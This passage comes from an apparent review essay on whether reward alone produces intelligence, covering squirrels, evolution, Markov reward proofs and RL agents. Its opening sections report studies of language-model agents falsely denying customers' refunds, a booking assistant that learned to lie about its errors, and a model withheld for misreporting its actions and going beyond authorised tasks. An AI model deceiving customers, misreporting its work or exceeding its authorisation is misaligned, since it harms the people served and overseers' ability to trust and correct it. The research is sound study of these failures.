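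A further difficulty in all these studies is to distinguish a lie from a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced a test called KnownLieBench that addresses it. A language model plays a customer-service agent in one of 112 cases, each based on a written legal rule or company policy. In 64 of them the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and they score the conversation for deception only if it answers correctly. The agent then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions:

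- The agent has no conflicting incentive.
- The agent has a private business objective that favours denying the claim, but no instruction to lie.
- The agent has explicit instructions to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

Of 18 models given only the business objective, some rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of case. Explicit instructions substantially raised the rate of false claims for most models. The models had already identified what the customer was owed, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their denials.

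The researchers then used the test to train models further. Rewarding honesty significantly reduced deception, but no reward aligned with the company's interests significantly increased it. Rewarding successful deception made the models' lies more successful in conversations without a conflicting incentive, but the models did not lie significantly more often under the business objective.

This result is compatible with Williams and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict. In the booking task, admitting the error reliably brought a bad rating, and lying avoided it. Lying may be rewarded less consistently when an agent serves a company's interests, for example because the agent can also protect the company's money by refusing politely or delaying. The test might also have missed a modest increase, since it has at most 64 relevant conversations per model for each combination of instructions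 and initial customer trust. Either way, an incentive to deceive does not guarantee that an agent will learn to deceive more. KnownLieBench establishes what the agent knows, but not how the agent represents the customer's knowledge, so even the clearest lies it records do not prove intentional deception.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported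 its work to users. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name.

The case is important because a developer considered the behaviour serious enough to withhold a commercial product, but it is weak evidence about the effects of reward. The press accounts give no rates and do not compare the model before and after RL. They indicate that the predecessor was also deceptive to some degree, so the problem was probably not entirely new. A model might report its actions inaccurately because it was rewarded for appearing to finish a task, or because it had a poor record of a long series of actions. To distinguish these, testers would need to check that the model could correctly state what it had done when it had no reason to conceal it, as KnownLieBench does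 for refunds. They could also vary whether the user had seen the actions, to test whether the model reported more accurately when the user could check.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use RL that rewards the correct behaviour. This could provide some of the missing evidence, because if the false reports became much rarer when only the reward had changed, that would suggest they depended on the reward. OpenAI would also have to look for other misleading behaviour, because the booking assistant that no longer learned to lie about its errors found another way to avoid admitting them.

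## The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the dispute over it, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's plan to correct its model with a better reward assumes that a developer can get a behaviour by rewarding it. Silver and colleagues proposed something more ambitious in 2021. In their view, nobody needs to reward memory, planning or bluffing as such, because an agent that pursues almost any reward in a rich enough world will need all of them. They ran no experiments for the paper, and slides from a course at McGill University call it a thought experiment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

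1. Rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. A squirrel's goal might be to keep its hunger low.
2. The natural world is so complex that an agent needs many abilities to collect much reward in it. To keep its hunger low, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to cache them, remember the places and bluff about them to potential thieves.
3. We can therefore understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This is the hypothesis.
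4. Trial and error is the most general way to maximise reward. An agent that keeps improving its total reward must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands.
5. Powerful RL agents in complex environments will therefore develop sophisticated intelligence in practice. This is the conjecture.

The hypothesis and the conjecture need different evidence. A squirrel born with every ability it would ever use could satisfy the hypothesis, but it would provide no evidence about whether agents can learn those abilities.

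Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains things that a separate goal for each ability would not, such as why an animal tells crocodiles from logs and why its abilities work together. They also expect the choice of reward to matter little. For example, an agent that earned one point for each round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, inventing tools and founding a company to collect more.

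Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn anything about lions. This knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. These concessions are consistent with the hypothesis, but they make the conjecture harder to test, because a defender can always say that an agent that failed to acquire an ability needed more experience or a better learning algorithm.

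Most of the hypothesis's empirical content is in the second step. If the highest possible reward requires memory, any agent that gets it has memory by definition. The open question is how often an environment requires a particular ability. Red squirrels guard their food in one place, so they have less need than grey squirrels to remember scattered sites or mislead thieves, although both must avoid hunger. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's foraging simulations, a simple rule collected almost as much food as elaborate inference. An environment puts little pressure on an agent to acquire an ability when a simpler substitute earns nearly the same reward.

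### Whether hunger explains caching

Relief from hunger poorly explains how caching began. Squirrels store food when they are already full, and Eibl-Eibesfeldt's isolated squirrels buried their first nut before any buried nut could have fed them. Hunger relief could still help a squirrel learn which nuts are worth burying.

A defender could answer that the hypothesis is only about how to understand the behaviour, so it doesn't matter how the squirrel acquired it. But hunger still seems to be the wrong quantity. A squirrel that cared only about its own hunger would have no reason to court a mate or feed its young, both of which use energy.

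Silver and colleagues have a better reply, that natural selection is itself a maximiser. They treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal and say that it drove the emergence of natural intelligence. On this account, selection explains the brain an animal is born with, and trial-and-error learning from an internal reward explains much of what the adult can do. This fits the behaviour of the isolated squirrels, because their ancestors could have gained from burying food even though the squirrels themselves had not.

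However, the reply changes the claim. Silver and colleagues define a reward as a number that the agent observes at every time step, and no squirrel observes its reproductive success. The squirrel is no longer the maximiser, and its hunger becomes one of several mechanisms that selection built because they tended to help squirrels reproduce. Only the selection claim remains, and biologists accepted that long before anyone applied RL to it. The squirrel also no longer supports the conjecture, because the fact that selection built an ability over many generations does not show that an individual could learn it from reward.

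Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that evolution maximises reproductive success. He points out that plants outweigh all other life, and that primates usually bear one infant at a time, which he considers a step backwards from litters. These examples are weak. Selection favours squirrels that outreproduce other squirrels, however much plants weigh, and a mother with one well-fed infant may leave more descendants than a mother with six hungry ones. Glukhov is more convincing when he says that much genetic change is neutral and that improving one trait often worsens another. Selection improves on existing variants and may never reach a maximum. This process can explain why better memory might spread among chickadees, but it doesn't justify assuming that every useful ability will appear.

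### Circularity and missing ingredients

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the argument circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then use reward maximisation to explain intelligence. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

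The descriptive claim also risks being circular, because some reward will fit almost any behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) confirms this for any fixed policy that needs no memory. A researcher can avoid the circularity by fixing the reward first and then looking for an ability that the reward does not specify. The Sokoban agents pass this test, because they earned points for getting boxes onto targets but learned to plan.

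The squirrel example fails this test because Silver and colleagues variously suggest hunger, pain, survival time and reproductive success as the squirrel's reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that calling the reward "survival" doesn't help anyone understand how a squirrel works or build an artificial agent that behaves like one.

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has supplied. A mouse put in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Pigeons were convenient subjects for experiments on reward partly because they peck at a lit key in a dark box even when pecking earns them nothing. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of its games, a representation of the board and a search procedure, although Silver and colleagues present the system as a success for reward.

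The reply to Roitblat depends on what "enough" means. Silver and colleagues mainly claim that an agent needs no objective besides reward, and they deliberately leave the agent's design open. Roitblat is right that reward alone produces nothing, but a design can supply much less than the finished ability. Bakker gave his network cells that could hold information, and training on reward determined what the cells held and when. Reward deserves less credit when the built-in parts are more specific. Brea and colleagues' simulated jay, for example, had a memory built for caching, and what it learned from reward was mostly how to use that memory.

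Glukhov sees the hypothesis as largely a return to behaviourism. Silver and colleagues say reinforcement learning differs because an agent can construct and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists never denied that animals have such states. He is probably right about the history, but the difference matters in practice because an agent without an internal state cannot solve Bakker's T-maze.

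Glukhov's best example is a kitchen robot described by Silver and colleagues, who say that a robot rewarded for cleanliness would need language to predict messes and social intelligence to encourage children to make fewer of them. Glukhov answers that the robot could also destroy the crockery and remove the family. It would still need perception and motor control, but not the social skill to persuade children. Maximising a reward can therefore require some abilities while leaving others optional, and a designer who cares which solution the agent finds has to specify more than cleanliness.

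Glukhov is less convincing about deception. Capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to get food, and he argues that nobody can measure the caller's gains and the group's costs on the same scale. But reward acts on the caller, so a monkey could learn to give false alarms from the food it gains, whatever they cost the others. This does not explain how the monkey produces the call or chooses when to give it.

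### One number for many needs

Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective but argue that animals have many, including food, water, safety and company. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. The invented figures below show a well-known limitation of adding up weighted scores.

| How the squirrel spends the day | Food | Safety | Equal weights | Food weighted at 70% | Food × safety |
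|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds in the open | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Feeds near cover | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Stays in the nest | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Feeding near cover scores 4 under any weights, while one of the extremes always scores at least 5. No weighting therefore favours the compromise, although a squirrel that needs both food and safety should choose it. But the product in the last column is also a single number, and a squirrel that received it as a reward at the end of the day would learn to feed near cover. The example therefore counts against weighted sums but not against other single rewards.

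Even this solution does not work for some goals. Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of food could compensate for the slightest loss of safety. No single number can represent such an ordering over a continuous range of outcomes. But real squirrels leave the nest to eat, so this may not be much of a problem for the account of squirrels.

Their biological evidence is more persuasive. An animal monitors salt through taste, signals from the gut and sensors that respond to the concentration of its blood. Dopamine seems to signal errors in predicting reward, so it is a poor candidate for the reward itself. Brain regions that appear to compare different rewards on a common scale change how they weight them when the animal becomes hungry or thirsty. A defender of the hypothesis can treat hunger and thirst as part of the animal's state and let the reward for food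 depend on them. This works mathematically, but most of the explanation then has to come from whatever sets the weights.

Keeping the quantities separate also helps when needs change. A learner that has recorded only its total reward must relearn which actions suit its new priorities, while one that has recorded food and water separately can reweigh them at once. The jays that looked for a different food after eating their fill of one behaved more like the second learner. Vamplew and colleagues still agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward could lead to knowledge, learning and imitation, but they doubt that it could account for the full complexity of human language and social life.

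Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as where it is and what it does there. One task it cannot express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any of the four directions but must keep to it.

A squirrel version of the problem shows why. Suppose a squirrel visits two sites in turn, and at each site it can bury a nut or eat one. We want it to do one of each, in either order. If the reward at each site depends only on the site and the action, then

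V(bury, eat) + V(eat, bury) = V(bury, bury) + V(eat, eat)

V is the total reward for the two visits. Both sides contain the same four rewards, so they are equal. Suppose both of the mixed plans we want earn the maximum, M. The left side is then 2M. Neither plan on the right can earn more than M, so each must earn exactly M. Any reward that makes both mixed plans optimal therefore also makes the two unwanted plans optimal.

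The problem disappears if the reward at the second site can depend on what the squirrel did at the first. The proof is therefore less about using a single number as the reward than about what information that number must take into account. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues tried random tasks in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions, they nearly always found some with no suitable Markov reward.

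Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and require five conditions:

- The preferences rank any two options, or treat them as equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
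- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed discount for that event, between 0 and 1.

When the preferences meet all five conditions, a reward r and a discount γ exist such that

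u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u is the value of a history, t is its first event, and h is everything that follows. This is the discounted return, except that the discount can vary from event to event. The squirrel with two sites violates the last condition, because after burying a nut it should prefer to eat, and after eating it should prefer to bury.

Some reasonable goals break the other conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals with incomparable parts. A person may be unable to rank justice against mercy, for example. The goal "get as much food as possible while keeping average risk below a set limit" can break the third condition. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

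These results bear more on the first step of the argument, that rewards can represent goals, than on the hypothesis itself. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older claim that rewards can express every goal, and Bowling and colleagues say they address only the older claim. Even if a single-number reward cannot express some goals, it may still be enough to train an agent to remember a sign. Abel and colleagues left for future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

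### What the genome supplies

Zador (2019) challenged the emphasis on learning two years before the reward-is-enough paper. In *A critique of pure learning*, he argues that genomes encode most animal behaviour, because animals become competent too quickly to have learned it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Deer mice build burrows like those of their biological parents even when mothers of another species raise them.

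He also explains why selection might favour innate abilities. Suppose members of one species perform at 98 per cent of their adult level at birth, while members of another start at 50 per cent and need a month to catch up. If the adults perform equally well, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month. Learning is advantageous when conditions vary within or between lifetimes. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

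A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so Zador thinks it must contain compressed rules for building the brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome could specify circuits with trillions of connections. The compression may explain why innate and learned abilities often work together. For example, rat pups have place cells the first time they explore outside the nest, but the places those cells represent depend on where the pups go.

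Zador disagrees with Silver and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept a role for innate knowledge and for learning, but Silver and colleagues expect learning to dominate in rich environments, while Zador thinks inheritance dominates in most animals. The evidence on caching supports Zador on the act of burying and the mechanisms of memory. A squirrel's memory of a particular nut must come from experience, though not necessarily from reward. This evidence does not rule out that a machine could learn what animals inherit.

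### Reward as a cause and as a goal

In a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to another common assumption, that an agent trained by RL will want reward. Turner points out that in most training methods, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network. The algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not include any representation of reward. For example, if an agent has never pressed a button that would give it unlimited reward, training has never reinforced pressing it.

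By the same reasoning, a squirrel whose habits came from hunger relief need not pursue hunger relief, and might simply be drawn to nuts and soft soil. Vamplew and colleagues similarly note that natural selection produces animals that seek food, sex and company but need not represent reproduction as a goal. The blind navigation agents kept heading for their destinations during testing, when they no longer received the step-by-step guidance that had been used to train them.

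Turner's point applies less well to some designs. DreamerV2, the foraging agent with a world model, used predicted reward in its internal calculations. Continued training also tends to change any policy that misses available reward, provided the agent sometimes tries the better action. Whether an agent comes to pursue reward itself therefore depends on the particular agent.

The hypothesis can accommodate all this, because an ability can serve reward without the agent pursuing reward itself. But this makes the agent's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. If we know only that an agent earned reward for collecting pebbles, we cannot be sure whether it will pursue pebbles, round objects or the reward signal when it can no longer pursue all three at once.

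### Experience, squirrels and zebras

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI systems had nearly exhausted what they could learn from human data, and that future agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and produced about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

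The essay modifies the 2021 position on the choice of reward by suggesting that a network could combine many measurements into one reward and adjust the combination in response to the user. If the user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. This gives some weight to the worries about multiple objectives and careless rewards, although the reward is still a single number. The reward is also much less arbitrary than a count of pebbles.

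In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models imitate people and lack real goals. He said that squirrels do not go to school, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in October that animals are not blank slates. A newborn zebra runs within about an hour, and it would not survive if it had to learn how by twitching its muscles at random. Pretraining, Karpathy said, is a crude substitute for evolution and gives a model a useful starting point before it learns from reward. He compared the resulting models to ghosts because they are made from text and imitate people.

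Sutton is right that a squirrel has no teacher to label its actions, but it doesn't learn to bury nuts from reward either. Karpathy's analogy explains why developers usually apply RL to pretrained models, though pretraining and natural selection supply very different things. A squirrel inherits its body, its drives and its way of burying nuts, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before RL begins. Any lies or plans the model later produces may therefore draw on human examples.

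The conjecture has had mixed results since then. In 2025 experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, RL extended small language models' abilities, but mainly on problems slightly harder than those the models could already solve. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's 2026 simulations, the model-free forager never found the best rule available to it, although that rule would have earned it more reward.

### Lifetimes and training steps

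Animals can learn from few trials. One of Thorndike's cats learned to escape from a box within 24 trials, rats learned which food a lever produced within 100 rewarded presses, and ravens learned to trade a bottle cap for food after about 35 training trials. The trained agents needed far more experience. The table converts their training steps into years of life for an animal that makes one decision a second for 12 hours a day, or about 15.8 million decisions a year.

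| Agents | Task | Training steps | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wispinski and colleagues' foragers | Leaving patches | 120 million | 7.6 years |
| Guez and colleagues' DRC | Sokoban | 1 billion | 63 years |
| Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators | Finding a point in a building | 2 billion | 127 years |

The conversion is rough because a blind navigator used a whole step to turn 10 degrees, so an animal might do in one decision what took the agent several. Even with a tenth of the steps, the navigators would have had almost 13 years of practice. Zador makes a similar comparison for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. One system trained on more than 10 million questions with answers, and a child would have to ask a question roughly every second for a year to receive a comparable number.

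The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because most of them started with random connections and the animals did not. If a million squirrels lived in each generation and a generation lasted a year, selection would have acted on a trillion lives in a million years. Each life provides little information, since selection depends only on how many offspring survive and not on which decisions helped. But over that many lives, selection can produce a brain that learns from very few trials.

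| | Natural selection | Lifetime learning | Agent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | Connections in one brain | Connections in a network |
| What guides the change | Differences in reproductive success | Food, pain and other signals, and much that involves no reward | A reward, often after training on other data |
| Starting point | Existing genomes | A brain that the genome helped to build | Random connections or a pretrained model |
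| What it leaves behind | Innate behaviour and ways of learning | Skills and memories | A policy, sometimes with a memory it can use at once |

Agent training has no exact counterpart in animals, because an agent that starts from random connections must gain through training what an animal gains through both selection and early learning. The agent's closest counterpart to a squirrel remembering a nut comes after training, when a blind navigator maps a building it has never entered, within 2,000 steps and without changing its connections. Comparing that ability with a squirrel's memory makes more sense than comparing the squirrel's first autumn with two billion steps of training.

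### What animals can tell us about agents

Animals are good evidence that memory and at least functional deception are possible in physical systems that nobody designed. They are weaker evidence that reward learning alone can produce these abilities, because natural selection contributed so much to them. Trained agents are now more direct evidence. Bakker's network learned to remember a sign and DeepNash learned to bluff, both from reward, without human examples, although programmers designed both networks.

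Similarities between environments support a somewhat stronger inference. Memory is useful when relevant information is out of sight, and misleading a rival can be useful when the rival acts on incomplete information. This is true for squirrels, poker players and programs, so studying a food-storing animal can suggest abilities that an agent's task might reward. But the drawbacks of each ability and the alternatives to it must also be similar. The navigation agents that could see, for example, may not have needed a map.

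How likely a given training method is to produce an ability is a separate question, and animal behaviour is very weak evidence about it. The likelihood depends on what the agent starts with, what it tries, how soon the reward arrives and how long training lasts. The booking assistant soon learned to lie when trained on users' ratings, but rewarding the customer-service models for serving a company's interests did not make them significantly more deceptive.
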